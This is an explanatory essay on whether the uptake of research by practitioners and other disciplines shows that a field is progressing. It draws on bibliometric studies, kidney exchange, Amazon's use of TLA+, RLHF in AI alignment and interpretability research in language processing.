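# Uptake of research by practitioners and other fields as a sign of progress

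## What uptake is and what it is meant to show

Uptake is the use of a field's result by people outside the field, in practice or in their own research. The person or organisation that uses the result is the adopter. A city engineer who sizes storm drains with a hydrologist's rainfall model is an adopter, and so is an economist who borrows a statistical test from genetics. Interest in uptake comes partly from concern about public spending. In *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization*, Landry, Amara and Lamari (2001) described a growing demand for figures on the use of university research and a perception that taxpayers were getting too little for their money.

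Uptake can also serve as a check on whether a field is making progress. A field's members can publish more and cite one another more every year without getting closer to solving the problem that justifies their funding. If engineers, clinicians, officials or researchers in other disciplines begin to rely on the field's results, that seems to be a different kind of evidence from publication and citation counts. Its strength depends on who uses which results, and why.

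### Growth without progress

*The Gerontocratization of Science*, a 2024 analysis of publication records, found that the yearly number of papers has grown exponentially across disciplines and that papers now collect more citations in their first two years than they used to. Longer reference lists alone could explain the rise in citations. Both trends are very weak evidence of whether a particular field has learned anything important.

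The citations in question are mostly internal, meaning that they come from other papers in the same field. They show that colleagues found a paper worth mentioning. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) examines how citation patterns change as a field grows, using 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. One measure compares a field's 50 most-cited papers in one year with the same list a year later, on a scale where 1 means that the order has stayed the same. The predicted correlation is 0.25 in a field that publishes 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in a field that publishes 100,000. The most-cited papers also take a larger share of citations as a field grows. In electrical and electronic engineering, the top 1% drew 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year and 16.7% when it published 100,000. Fewer new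 papers displace older work, too. By the study's measure, 49% of new papers disrupt earlier research more than they build on it in a field of 1,000 papers a year, compared with 13% in a field of 100,000.

Their explanation has two parts. Readers with too much to read rely on famous papers as landmarks, and authors respond by tying their own work to those papers. Meanwhile, so many new ideas arrive at once that none holds attention for long enough to spread through the field. Chu and Evans acknowledge that they cannot rule out other causes with their data, although field size had an effect beyond that of time. A more basic limit is that one would expect a stable list of classics both in a stagnant field and in one that settled its foundations early and moved on to the details. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that more papers bring more new central ideas, but it does not show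 which fields have stalled.

To judge a field's progress, one needs to know what the field was supposed to achieve. Its central problem is the one it says it exists to solve, as distinct from useful things found on the way. For example, according to *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes* (2024), a work in the philosophy of science, neuroscience has provided many functional explanations but left the actual problem of consciousness untouched. Some philosophers would disagree, because they hold that once science has explained what the brain does, nothing about consciousness is left to explain. In their view, neuroscientists have been working on the central problem all along. This disagreement is about what the problem is, so counting papers, citations or adopters will not settle it. A judge should therefore write down the central problem before looking at the evidence, preferably in words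 the field used before its celebrated results came in.

### How much the adopter commits

People use the word "uptake" for different acts, even in implementation science, the study of how health services put research into practice. *Ten years of implementation outcomes research*, a review of that literature, treats "uptake" as another name for adoption, which covers the intent, the initial decision or the action to employ something. *Embracing dynamic public health policy impacts in infectious diseases responses* distinguishes the two, defining adoption as the decision to recommend a measure and uptake as its actual use. If a hospital board decides to buy a device, that counts as uptake in the review's sense, but in the stricter sense there is no uptake until someone uses the device. The stricter sense is safer for judging a field, since forming an intention takes almost no effort.

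Even actual use comes in grades. The table below orders them by how much they commit the adopter.

| Form of uptake | What the adopter has done | What the adopter stands to lose if the result is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Passing citation from another discipline (an extramural citation) | Mentioned the paper, often in a string of others | Almost nothing |
| Citation in a patent or guideline | Put the result on record in a document with legal or professional weight | Some credibility, and more once people act on the document |
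| Trial use | Spent money and staff time on the result for a limited period | The cost of the trial |
| Routine use | Reorganised ordinary work around the result | The cost of poor outcomes and of switching back |
| Routine use that continues after the results are in | Seen how the result performed, and kept it | The same costs, without the excuse of not having known |

The bottom row needs a qualification, because continued use is strong evidence only if someone measured the outcomes and the adopter would have stopped had they been bad. *The unpredictable journeys of spreading, sustaining and scaling healthcare innovations*, a review of work on how new practices spread, lists a definition of sustainability from Greenhalgh and colleagues, which is making an innovation routine until it becomes obsolete. A practice can meet that definition without anyone having checked whether it works. The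 definition also implies that dropping a method because a better one has arrived is not a sign that the method failed.

Landry and colleagues tested an older scale of this kind, which they called a ladder, by sending a questionnaire to social scientists at Canadian universities in 1998. They received 1,229 usable replies. The ladder has six rungs, listed here with the number of scholars who reached each: the researcher transmits results to practitioners (868); the practitioners read and understand them (800); they cite them in their own reports (630); they make an effort to adopt them (534); the results influence a decision (460); and the results give rise to applications (412). About a third of the scholars reached the top, and 29% had never passed their results to practitioners. The largest drop after that initial one was at citation, where 170 of the 800 scholars whose work practitioners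 had read and understood got no further.

These figures probably overstate how much the research was used. The scholars were reporting on their own work, and an answer of "sometimes" was enough to count as reaching a rung. The figures also count scholars rather than results, so a researcher with one application and twenty ignored papers could appear at the top. The climb up each of the first five rungs depended on how receptive the scholars judged practitioners to be, but whether the scholars had focused their projects on practitioners' needs made no significant difference at any rung. A result can go unused because the people most likely to adopt it were not ready for it, and its lack of uptake is then poor evidence that it was bad.

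Adopters can also use research for reasons that have nothing to do with its quality. Landry and colleagues describe "symbolic" use, in which practitioners and decision-makers cite research to legitimize views they already hold. If a minister's office settles on a policy and then looks for a paper to support it, the official document will cite that paper just as it would cite one that had changed the minister's mind.

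Two further measures from *Ten years of implementation outcomes research* help in assessing claims of wide uptake. Penetration is the number of people who receive an intervention divided by the number who could have received it. Suppose 40 of a region's 50 hospitals own a screening tool, but their staff have used it on 200 of 10,000 eligible patients. Uptake is 80% if we count hospitals, but penetration among patients is only 2%. Fidelity is how closely adopters follow the intervention as its designers intended it. If the hospitals have changed the tool until little of the original remains, their satisfaction with it is weak evidence about the research behind it.

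### Uptake as evidence

The likelihood ratio expresses how strong each of these forms of uptake is as evidence for a claim. It is the probability of observing the uptake if the claim is true, divided by the probability of observing it if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means that the observation should not change anyone's mind.

Take an invented field that studies landslides, whose central problem is to predict when a given slope will fail. A funder thinks there is a 20% chance that the field has made real progress on this in the past decade, which is odds of 1 to 4. She then learns that most mountain railways run the field's warning software as a matter of routine. Suppose the chance of this is 60% if the field has made progress and 20% if it has not, since some railways would buy the software anyway to satisfy an insurer. The likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 20, or 3. To update, she multiplies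 her odds by the ratio:

1/4 × 3 = 3/4

Odds of 3 to 4 are a probability of about 43%, so she should take the field more seriously than before but still think it more likely than not that the progress is missing.

Suppose she had learned only that geographers had started to cite landslide papers. That might be 90% likely with progress and 75% likely without it, a ratio of 1.2, and her estimate would rise from 20% to about 23%. Or suppose the railways had compared ten winters of warnings with the actual slides and kept the software. If that is 40% likely with progress and 4% likely without it, the ratio is 10 and her estimate rises to about 71%. The geographers' citations were by far the most likely of these observations if the field had made progress, but they were weak evidence because they were nearly as likely if it had not.

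The funder cannot multiply by 10 and then by 3 again, because the railways that kept the software after ten winters are among those that ran it routinely. If twenty railways bought the software because a neighbour had it, their purchases add little evidence beyond the neighbour's own. If she had found no routine use, the ratio would be 40 divided by 80, or one half, and her estimate would fall to about 11%. That estimate is only as reliable as her guess that progress would have found willing adopters 60% of the time, and the Canadian survey suggests that such guesses should allow for adopters who are not receptive.

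A likelihood ratio also depends on the claim being tested. Ten winters of good warnings might be very strong evidence that the software is useful to railways. They would be much weaker evidence that the field understands why slopes fail, because a crude alarm triggered by heavy rain might warn nearly as well.

### Alignment and RLHF

This last point is at the centre of a dispute in artificial intelligence. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, including when they cannot check its work. Some definitions are broader; *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) includes social, legal and ethical principles as well as human intentions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), one of the field's most widely used methods, fits one model to people's judgements and uses it to train another towards outputs that people are predicted to prefer.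 *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls RLHF the foundational technique of the current era in alignment and states that all the leading laboratories use it. The company statements it cites show only that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each use the method or have used it.

Either way, this is routine use by major AI developers, well down the table of commitment. It is disputed as a sign of progress because those companies have more than one reason to use RLHF. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the safety rationale that if human raters consistently reward harmless behaviour, training will make safer outputs more probable. It also notes that a model is often erratic and bad at following instructions after its initial training, and that RLHF for helpfulness makes it more usable, which even a company with no interest in safety would want. *Security practices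 in AI development* (2025) goes further and classes RLHF as a way to adapt a model to a domain, with no guarantee of safety. On this account, treating RLHF as a safety procedure requires assuming that the raters' preferences allow training to remove every unsafe capability the model started with.

Defenders of the research reply that a field has to build simple solutions before it can find out how they fail. The adopters may also not be outsiders. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* traces Anthropic's use of RLHF to a paper by the company's own alignment team. A company's use of its own researchers' method is less independent evidence of progress than a railway's purchase from a university.

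### What a judge has to ask

Anyone who judges a field by its uptake has to answer four questions in order, because a poor answer to an early question weakens the later answers.

1. How much uptake is there? The answer should give the form of use and the share of possible adopters, as well as the raw number.
2. Could the adopters tell what works? The railways could, once they had ten winters of records. A railway that never compared warnings with slides could not.
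3. Does the adopted result bear on the central problem? Better drainage beside the track might save more lives than any forecast and still leave the prediction of landslides where it was.
4. Did the adopters choose the result for the property the field cares about? If the railways bought the software for a discount on their insurance, its spread is a measure of the discount.

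## Why outsiders might judge a field better than its own citations do

The main reason to value uptake is that adopters who build on a mistaken paper may lose money, equipment or a patient, while researchers who cite a colleague's mistaken paper usually lose nothing. Members of a field also share assumptions from their training, such as which measurements to trust, but whether a slope above a railway holds doesn't depend on those assumptions. And because researchers depend on one another for reviews, jobs and grants, they have reasons to be generous about each other's work that a railway engineer using landslide research does not have.

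These differences make uptake stronger evidence that a claim is true, because false claims are less likely to be taken up. Colleagues may cite a false claim for decades, but an adopter who loses by using it will probably stop if the loss is visible.

### How citation turned a doubtful claim into a fact

Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced a single claim through the published literature. The claim is that in sporadic inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, patients' muscle fibres produce beta amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, which then injures the fibres. Greenberg, a neurologist, found 242 papers that discussed the claim and classed the 675 citations they gave for their statements about it as supportive, neutral or critical.

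He then compared ten papers that reported experimental data. Four supported the claim, all from one laboratory, and six weakened or refuted it. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to the ten papers. Three of the neglected papers came from independent laboratories, which had examined 35 patients in total. They saw no affected fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven, although a typical biopsy contains thousands of fibres. Two more came from the same laboratory as the supportive papers and reported that related molecules also appeared in regenerating muscle in other diseases.

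Papers with no data of their own did much to spread the claim. Greenberg traced chains of citation, in which one paper cites a second that cites a third, and found that 95% of the chains passed through four review articles by one research group. Later papers also overstated the evidence they cited. One paper suggested that amyloid deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease, and a later paper cited it when stating as fact that the deposits come before other damage. Another team found none of the protein in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two, but three later papers cited that result as confirmation of the claim.

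Greenberg suggests that this literature may be an information cascade, in which people go along with the prevailing view because it serves them better than acting on their own knowledge. Authors who repeat an accepted claim find it easier to publish and win grants. An adopter who would lose by relying on a false claim has a reason to act on their own knowledge instead.

Greenberg did no experiments on whether the claim is true, so his study shows only that the claim was more widely accepted than the evidence justified. He also chose the claim for its importance to patients, and one case can't show how common the problem is. But there are signs of it elsewhere. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer*, a review of surgery for cancer that has spread to the lungs, mapped the citations in 51 follow-up studies. Surgeons who believed in the operation cited one another heavily, while an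 article that questioned it received two citations. *Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects of bisphenol A* found that papers reporting harm from bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, were 1.5 times as likely to be cited as those that didn't.

### Citations and failed replications

A replication repeats a study with new data to see whether the result holds. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, found that papers that failed this test were cited more than papers that passed, so citations did not track reliability among the papers they studied. They used 80 papers from three large replication projects: 41 from psychology, 18 from economics and 21 from the journals *Nature* and *Science*. A paper counted as replicated if the new study found a statistically significant effect in the same direction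 as the original.

By the end of 2019, the papers that failed had received an average of 153 more citations each than the papers that passed, or about 16 more a year. The gap remained after the projects published the failures. In a sample of later citations to the failed papers, only 12% acknowledged that the result had not held up.

*Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2024), a blog post named after the paper, warns that the press release misread the result when it stated that the failed papers "are cited 153 times more", because 153 is a difference in the number of citations, not a multiple. The post also includes an objection from a reader, Carol Ting, that one replication on one side of a statistical threshold does not settle whether a result is real. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy concede that a replication is a noisy measure of a whole paper, and that the citation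 gap is small and not significant in the psychology project alone.

Evidence on whether citation patterns correct themselves is mixed. *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (Clark, Connor and Isch, 2023) examines 228 psychology papers that failed to replicate and estimates that a published failure was associated with an average 14% fall in citations, which still leaves a failed paper with most of its citations. In economics, *Is Economics Self-Correcting?* (Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer) finds that critical comments in a leading journal made no difference to the citations of the papers they criticised, even when the comments identified substantial problems. The safest conclusion is that a high citation count is a poor guide to reliability, at least in these subjects. It is less certain whether a high count is evidence that a paper is unreliable.

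The most useful result for the case for uptake is that experts in each field, betting before the replications, predicted well which results would hold up. The papers they bet against were, on average, the more heavily cited ones. The Population Association of America's *Collection of Papers Reporting SCORE Outcomes* (2026) describes a similar result from a later, larger programme, in which experts were reasonably accurate at forecasting which social science findings would replicate. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), one of the programme's papers, reports that only 49.3% of 164 papers replicated.

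Experts could apparently recognise many doubtful results when they had an incentive to judge them correctly, yet those results kept accumulating citations. The people betting were insiders, so having something to lose by being wrong may matter more than being an outsider. The comparison is imperfect because the bettors answered a direct question about replication, while an author may cite a paper for many other reasons. The citation counts also came from Google Scholar, which covers all disciplines, so they don't support the idea that citations from outside the field, which carry just as little risk for the person citing, are any better.

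### Kidney exchange

In kidney exchange, people with a great deal to lose adopted a piece of economic theory. Many patients with failing kidneys have a relative or friend who is willing to donate one, but the patient's immune system would attack it. US law forbids buying and selling organs, but these patients can sometimes get a compatible kidney by swapping donors with another patient.

Suppose Ana needs a kidney and has blood type A. Her husband Ben is willing to give her one, but he has type B. In another city, Carl needs a kidney and has type B, while his sister Dora is willing to donate but has type A. In a two-pair swap, Dora gives a kidney to Ana and Ben gives one to Carl.

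1. Each hospital enters its pair's blood types and the patient's known antibodies in a shared registry.
2. A computer program finds that Dora's kidney should suit Ana and that Ben's should suit Carl.
3. Laboratories test each patient's blood against cells from the new donor, in case the records missed a dangerous antibody.
4. Surgeons operate on all four people at about the same time. If Dora gave her kidney first and Ben then changed his mind, Carl would have no transplant and his sister would have no kidney left to trade.

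A chain avoids this last risk. It begins with a donor who gives a kidney to a stranger, Ana, and asks for nothing in return. Ben then gives to Carl, Dora gives to the patient in a third pair, and the chain continues until the last donor gives to someone on the waiting list who has no donor. The surgeons can spread the operations over weeks or months because every pair receives a kidney before it gives one. If Ben backs out after Ana's transplant, Carl loses that opportunity, but he and Dora can still join another exchange.

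Surgeons had already arranged a few kidney swaps by 2004. That year, the economists Alvin Roth, Tayfun Sönmez and Utku Ünver showed how to organise them with matching theory, which studies how to pair people with each other or with goods when this can't be done through prices. They then worked with transplant surgeons to set up an exchange in New England.

A small example shows what the theory adds. Suppose pair 1 could swap with pair 2 or pair 3, and pair 2 could also swap with pair 4. A coordinator who books operations for pairs 1 and 2 gets two transplants and leaves pairs 3 and 4 without a match. If she matches 1 with 3 and 2 with 4, she gets four. With hundreds of pairs and possible chains, nobody can find the best combination by eye.

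The National Kidney Registry, a US organisation that arranges exchanges, began in 2008 and had reached 5,000 transplants by June 2021. By October 2025 it had passed 11,000, according to Shannon, Fleming and Fonk's *U.S. Government Cost Savings Driven by the National Kidney Registry* (2025). The registry expected to handle about 30% of US transplants from living donors in 2025. UNOS's *U.S. surpasses 49,000 organ transplants while deceased organ donations dip* (2026) gives the national total of living-donor transplants for that year as 6,521, so a 30% share would be nearly 2,000.

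These figures come from the National Kidney Registry itself, and they overstate the number of swaps because they include other arrangements, such as vouchers and some direct donations. National data give a better idea of who benefits. Some patients have antibodies against the tissue of most possible donors, which makes a compatible relative unlikely. *Temporal trends in kidney paired donation in the United States* reports that half of the living-donor transplants in this group in 2021 came through paired donation. The same study found that 40% of transplant programmes did no paired donations that year, so even a successful method can go unused by many of its possible adopters.

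None of these sources separates the contribution of matching theory from that of better logistics or tissue testing. Still, surgeons would probably not have kept using a matching method for so long if its matches had regularly failed in the laboratory or the operating theatre.

### Formal methods at Amazon

Engineers at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, adopted TLA+, a product of theoretical computer science. TLA+ is a language developed by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport for writing formal specifications, which describe a design in mathematical notation and state rules the design must never break, such as that no stored data may disappear. A program called a model checker works through every sequence of events the specification allows, for a system of limited size, and reports any sequence that breaks a rule.

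*How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2015) describes how this came about. In January 2012 Amazon launched DynamoDB, a database that keeps copies of customers' data in several data centres. The engineer who designed the copying had simulated lost, duplicated and reordered messages, run long stress tests on real hardware, and written informal proofs that caught several early bugs. He then learned TLA+ and wrote a specification in a couple of weeks. The model checker found a bug that could lose data after a series of failures and recoveries. The shortest series that triggered it had 35 steps, and design reviews, code reviews and testing had all missed the bug. Amazon could not dismiss it as too unlikely to matter, because its engineers had often seen equally complicated combinations of events.

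Other teams had similar results. The checker found two subtle bugs in a new network algorithm for S3, Amazon's storage service. Another algorithm had a bug that was missed in several reviews and found only after months of testing. An engineer new to TLA+ spent two weeks learning the language and specifying the algorithm, and the checker found the bug in seconds. It also showed that the fix his team had already designed and reviewed did not work.

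After the first successes, the engineers kept using the method because it let them test changes to a running system on the specification first. Some of those changes made the systems faster, and the engineers would not have dared to make them without the check. The method was also quick to learn, with beginners getting useful results in two to three weeks. By the time of the article, seven teams had used TLA+ on ten large systems, and managers were setting aside time for it in their annual plans. In a presentation for Amazon, Schwiderski-Grosche (2023) put the total at dozens of projects over more than ten years.

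This account comes from the people who brought TLA+ to Amazon, who had no comparison group of teams working without it. Their belief that more testing would never have found the DynamoDB bug is a judgement. The bug is harder to dispute, because an engineer can follow the 35 steps and see the data disappear. In another project, two engineers wrote separate specifications of the same algorithm in different styles and found the same critical bug.

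The method also has limits, which its users acknowledge. It checks the design, but they do not know whether the finished code follows that design. It also cannot predict breakdowns in which a brief slowdown makes customers' machines repeat their requests until the servers can no longer keep up. Amazon's experience is therefore good evidence that computer scientists have learned to find faults in complicated designs, but much weaker evidence that they can guarantee working software.

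### What the two cases have in common

In both cases the adopters could check a result that they could not easily have produced. The best set of swaps among hundreds of pairs is hard to find, but a coordinator can count the transplants in a proposed set and a laboratory can test each match. Similarly, it is not hard to read the 35 steps that lead to a fault once someone has found it. Some critics of interpretability, the study of why AI models behave as they do, ask for the same kind of check when they demand that the field prove useful to engineers.

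The adopters would also have been harmed if the result was wrong. Amazon would have lost its customers' data and their trust. In kidney exchange, patients carry most of the risk, but if an exchange collapses, the surgeon has to face them and her programme has wasted scarce operating time.

Finally, the adopters wanted roughly what the field was trying to achieve. Matching theorists look for arrangements that leave no worthwhile trade undone, and for a surgeon each such trade gives another patient a working kidney. Researchers in formal methods want to establish whether a design obeys its rules, which is what the DynamoDB engineer needed to know. But Amazon's engineers also valued their specifications as documentation for new colleagues, and might have kept writing them even if the model checker had found very little. The bugs it found are therefore better evidence of progress than the number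 of teams writing specifications.

These success stories show only that uptake can reveal progress under good conditions, not how often those conditions hold.

### Adopters who cannot follow the work

One objection is that outsiders often cannot judge a field's work. Few surgeons could check a proof in matching theory, and few database engineers could have written a model checker. They may rely instead on the work's reputation, which comes largely from the citations and prizes that uptake was supposed to correct. In that case, their adoption of the work would reflect the field's own opinion rather than an independent judgment.

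Suppose the funder assessing landslide research already knows the field is well regarded. If railways buy well-regarded software at the same rate whether or not it works, their purchases have a likelihood ratio of 1 and are no evidence that it works, even if every railway in the country has bought it.

Reputation did play a part at Amazon. Newcombe and his colleagues gained confidence in TLA+ because Lamport had also designed a widely used algorithm in their own area, and because engineers at another computer company had used the language on processor designs. But Lamport's reputation and the earlier use only led Newcombe to try it. He had first tried Alloy, another specification language, on a difficult algorithm, then specified the same algorithm in TLA+. He preferred TLA+ because Alloy could not express some of the data structures Amazon needed. His colleagues were still too busy to take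 it up, and TLA+ spread only after it had found the bugs in DynamoDB.

Most software engineers thought formal methods were impractical, so the Amazon group at first avoided the words "formal", "verification" and "proof" when presenting the methods to colleagues. Adoption despite a poor reputation is stronger evidence of progress than adoption helped by a good one, because the adopters must have had some other reason.

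Newcombe had changed his own mind because of a study in which another researcher used Alloy to find serious bugs in Chord, a system for organising data across a network. Experts at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had designed Chord, and it had won an award for work that had held up over ten years. Anyone judging Chord by its standing in the field would have had no reason to suspect those bugs.

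The objection is much stronger where results are slow to appear or hard to read. Greenberg examined nine successful grant proposals that discussed the amyloid claim and found biased citation or invented support in eight. A funder from outside the specialty who relied on those proposals would have encountered the same one-sided literature, and no quick test would have corrected her mistake. The effects of many medical treatments are equally hard for a doctor to see in individual patients, and doctors have sometimes adopted treatments that did not work. So it helps to ask what an adopter checked after the first trial, and whether a bad result would have been visible.

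## How uptake is counted and compared with citation inside the field

Researchers can't observe every engineer, doctor and official who might use a study, so they usually measure uptake by counting references in other disciplines' journals, in patents, in government documents and in the news. They also have to decide which papers belong to the field and what to divide the count by. Either decision can change the result even if use of the research stays the same.

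### Citations from other disciplines

After the 2008 financial crisis, critics accused academic economists of writing only for one another and for the finance industry. *Inside Job or Deep Impact?* (Angrist, Azoulay and colleagues, 2017) tested this by measuring how often 16 other disciplines cited economics between 1970 and 2015.

They defined each discipline by a "trunk" journal, usually the flagship of the main American professional association, and the 50 journals it cited most in any decade. They then assigned every journal to at most one discipline. If a finance journal cited the core economics journals much more than the core finance journals, they moved it to economics. This prevents double counting but can hide uptake, because the more a finance journal relies on economics, the more likely its references are to count as internal.

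Their measure is a share of the citing discipline's references. For sociology in a given year, it is:

share = sum over sociology journals of (journal's weight × fraction of its references that go to economics)

The weights add up to 1 and depend on how often sociology's trunk journal cites each journal, so a leading journal counts for more than an obscure one. Suppose sociology had only two journals, one with a weight of 0.7 and 4% of its references to economics, and the other with a weight of 0.3 and 10% of its references to economics. The share would be 0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 10%, or 5.8%.

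A plain count of citations would rise whenever sociologists published more papers or wrote longer reference lists. Using the share of citations removes both effects, but it doesn't adjust for some disciplines citing outsiders more than others do. Political scientists, for example, cite the other social sciences much more than psychologists do. Angrist and colleagues therefore compared the shares that each discipline gives to economics and to the other social sciences. If sociologists give economics twice the share they give political science, their general openness to outsiders can't explain the difference.

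By this measure, economics was the most cited social science in 7 of the 16 disciplines and roughly tied for first in two more. Its share of references in operations research, the mathematical study of how to run complex organisations, about doubled after the late 1990s to around 13%. Its share grew in computer science from almost nothing before 1990 to about 1%, but fell in finance from over 40% in the 1970s to just under 30%. Angrist and colleagues (2020) also report a clear overall rise in the influence of economics.

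Different disciplines cited different parts of economics. By 2015 nearly 70% of the citations from other social sciences went to empirical papers, and 80% of those from sociology did. About half of the citations from mathematical disciplines went to theory and another quarter to econometrics, which develops statistical methods. Most of the new interest from computer scientists was in game theory and mechanism design, which are closely related to the matching theory behind kidney exchange. A citation total for all of economics is therefore not much use for judging whether economic theory has made progress, because it includes citations such as those from sociologists, which are mostly evidence about empirical work. Anyone judging a field's progress should count only citations to the part of the field that works on its central problem.

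The method is least reliable where citations are few. Mathematics articles rarely cite economics, so a single article from 2003 that cited many game theory papers produced a visible bump in the trend. The database also covers books and conference papers poorly, so Angrist and colleagues left out history, the humanities and most of engineering. Their totals therefore miss any use of economists' results by civil engineers.

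Angrist and colleagues also count critical citations, on the grounds that a critic at least found the work worth answering. That is reasonable for a measure of influence, but a sociologist who cites an economic model to reject it has not adopted it.

### Patents, government documents and news

Other traces come from outside universities altogether. Yin, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Science as a Public Good*, matched papers from every field to US patents, to news reports and to about 6 million US government documents, using software to pick out the references in the documents. To compare fields of different sizes they defined a Relative Consumption Index:

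index = (share of the field's papers that the documents cite) ÷ (share of all papers that the documents cite)

If government documents cite 3% of papers on landslides and 1% of papers in general, landslide research has an index of 3. Because the index compares percentages, a field doesn't score higher just for having more papers.

The results depend heavily on the kind of document. Computer science, materials science and mathematics score much higher in patents than in government documents or news. The social sciences do well in government documents and news but badly in patents. The humanities score low in all three, and biology was the only field above average in all of them. A low patent count is weak evidence against a social science, because sociologists seldom produce anything a company could patent.

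Yin and colleagues also asked whether the papers used in public are the ones that scientists cite most. They called a paper a hit if it was in the top 1% for citations in its field and year. Depending on the version of their data, 14% to 16% of the papers in government documents were hits, as were about 18% of those in the news and 9% to 11% of those in patents. Of the papers that appeared in all three, over 70% were hits.

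By these percentages, a hit is about 17 times as likely as an ordinary paper to be cited in a government document. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 papers are hits, and that government documents cite 100 of the 10,000, including 15 hits. A hit then has a 15% chance of being cited. The other 85 cited papers come from the 9,900 ordinary ones, which each have a chance of less than 0.9%.

So uptake and citation are far from independent. A funder who already thinks better of a paper because colleagues cite it heavily should raise her opinion by less when she finds it in a government report, because heavily cited papers are more likely to appear there. But most of the papers that officials use are not among the most cited, so government documents provide information that a list of the most cited papers does not.

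Yin and colleagues take the overlap as reassurance that the public draws on good science. That follows only if citations are a guide to quality, and the replication studies in psychology and economics give reasons to doubt that they are. Officials may have found the papers because they were famous, and press coverage may have brought some papers more citations. The overlap remained when the team controlled for journal and authors, so their prestige does not fully explain it. Finding out what uptake adds to citations as a sign of quality would require comparing papers with the same citation rank to see whether those used outside the field hold up better.

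Funding poses a similar problem. Across 294 subfields, the three indices together account for about two-thirds of the variation in public funding per paper. This could mean that governments fund useful subjects, or that well-funded subjects can afford the large studies that officials and journalists notice. A funder who awarded money by uptake would largely repeat earlier funding decisions.

Uptake of AI research can also be counted in code repositories, where programmers publish software. *The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development* (Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia, 2024) looked for 1,747 papers in US patents and GitHub repositories. The papers were published between 2015 and 2022 and covered fairness, privacy, accountability, explainability and sustainability. Of these, 97 (about 6%) appeared in patents and 860 (49%) in repositories. As in the wider data,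 the papers in patents were unusually well cited. They made up 5% of the fairness papers but had a quarter of the citations in that area, and 8% of the sustainability papers but had half of the citations.

Neither percentage is a good estimate of uptake. The patent figure is too low for recent papers, because papers took more than eight years on average to reach a patent. The repository figure is probably too high. Code that scientists post for their own papers doesn't show that anyone else has used the research, but Septiandri and colleagues describe no step that removes it, and they built part of their sample from a website that lists papers with published code.

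They also conclude that responsible AI lags behind computer vision and language processing, where they report that 16.9% and 18.7% of papers reach patents or repositories. Their own figures don't support this, since about half of the responsible AI papers had reached a repository, so the two sets of percentages must measure different things.

### Interpretability within language processing

Document counts don't show what researchers think they have used. In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) combined a citation count with a survey to study interpretability research in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. Critics had complained that this research gives model builders little they can act on. The study defined interpretability broadly, including most work analysing how language models behave as well as work on their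 internal computations.

Mosbach and colleagues collected the papers from two leading conferences between 2018 and 2023, together with the papers that these cited and the papers that cited them, 185,384 in all. Most citations to interpretability papers came from outside the subfield, but the outside share was much the same for other subfields. Any one subfield is small next to everything else in the data, so a large outside share is expected and is not by itself a sign of strong uptake.

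The split between citations from inside and outside the field is also imprecise. Conference records gave the subfield of the original papers, but a computer program had to infer the rest from titles and abstracts. In two tests of whether it could recognise interpretability papers, it was right 78% and 88% of the time. Some of the citations counted as outside will therefore be interpretability researchers citing each other.

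A citation can also be a passing mention, so the team looked at the 50 most cited papers from outside the subfield, which mostly introduced popular models, methods and datasets. According to automatic labels from the database Semantic Scholar, interpretability work had strongly influenced 22 of them. The other 28 were not strongly influenced by any of it, so much of the most successful work in language processing could evidently be done without interpretability research.

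There are signs of real use further down the ranking. The team read the titles and abstracts of 456 outside papers strongly influenced by at least one of the ten most cited interpretability papers, and found that over a third proposed a new method. Some offered ways to reduce bias in models and drew on datasets that test for stereotypes. Someone who thinks of interpretability as the study of a model's internal workings might not count a stereotype dataset as interpretability, and would then have fewer examples of uptake.

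The survey had 138 respondents, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability. Of the 138, 133 called interpretability research important. Most thought that progress in language processing would have been slower without it but not impossible. The typical respondent from outside the subfield used its concepts "sometimes". 72% of respondents thought the research very important for work on bias, while 31% thought it unimportant for engineering large language models.

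Respondents who worked on interpretability, read a lot of it or often used its concepts rated its effect on progress lower than the others did. They may know the field better. Mosbach and colleagues also suggest that these respondents were rating the average paper, while outsiders had read only the famous ones. In either case, praise from people who know a few outstanding results is a poor basis for judging a whole field.

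People who dislike interpretability were probably less likely to answer a survey about it. Of those who did answer, 41% were doctoral students, and only one was an industry practitioner who was not a researcher. The survey is therefore evidence about how researchers in one discipline see a neighbouring subfield, but it provides almost none about whether AI companies use interpretability in their products.

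### How inward-looking a whole field is

A subfield can be popular with neighbouring areas while its discipline as a whole becomes more isolated from other fields. *We are Who We Cite* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2023) examined how connected language processing as a whole is to other fields, using about 77,000 papers, 3.1 million citations from those papers and 1.8 million citations to them.

One of their measures is a diversity index, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of citations from each field. If 80% of a field's citations come from computer science and 20% from linguistics, the index is 1 − (0.64 + 0.04), or 0.32. If each supplies half, it is 0.5. For citations to language processing, the index fell from 0.59 in 1980 to 0.42 in 2010 and 0.31 in 2020. By 2020, 81% of the citations came from computer science, up from about 64% in 1990.

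Language researchers also cited their own field more. The share of their references that went to other language processing papers rose from 5% in 1980 to 20% in 2000 and 40% in 2020. Wahle and colleagues call the field's lack of engagement with other research "an indictment", and they note that psychology and linguistics have also grown, but without as large a shift toward citing their own fields.

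The trend is real, but growth probably explains part of it. In 1980 there was little language processing to cite, so 5% was an unusually low starting point, and by 2022 the field had only reached the average for the 23 fields in the study. Growth can also distort the diversity index. When computer science expands faster than linguistics, its share of the citations rises and the index falls, even if each linguist still cites language processing as often as before.

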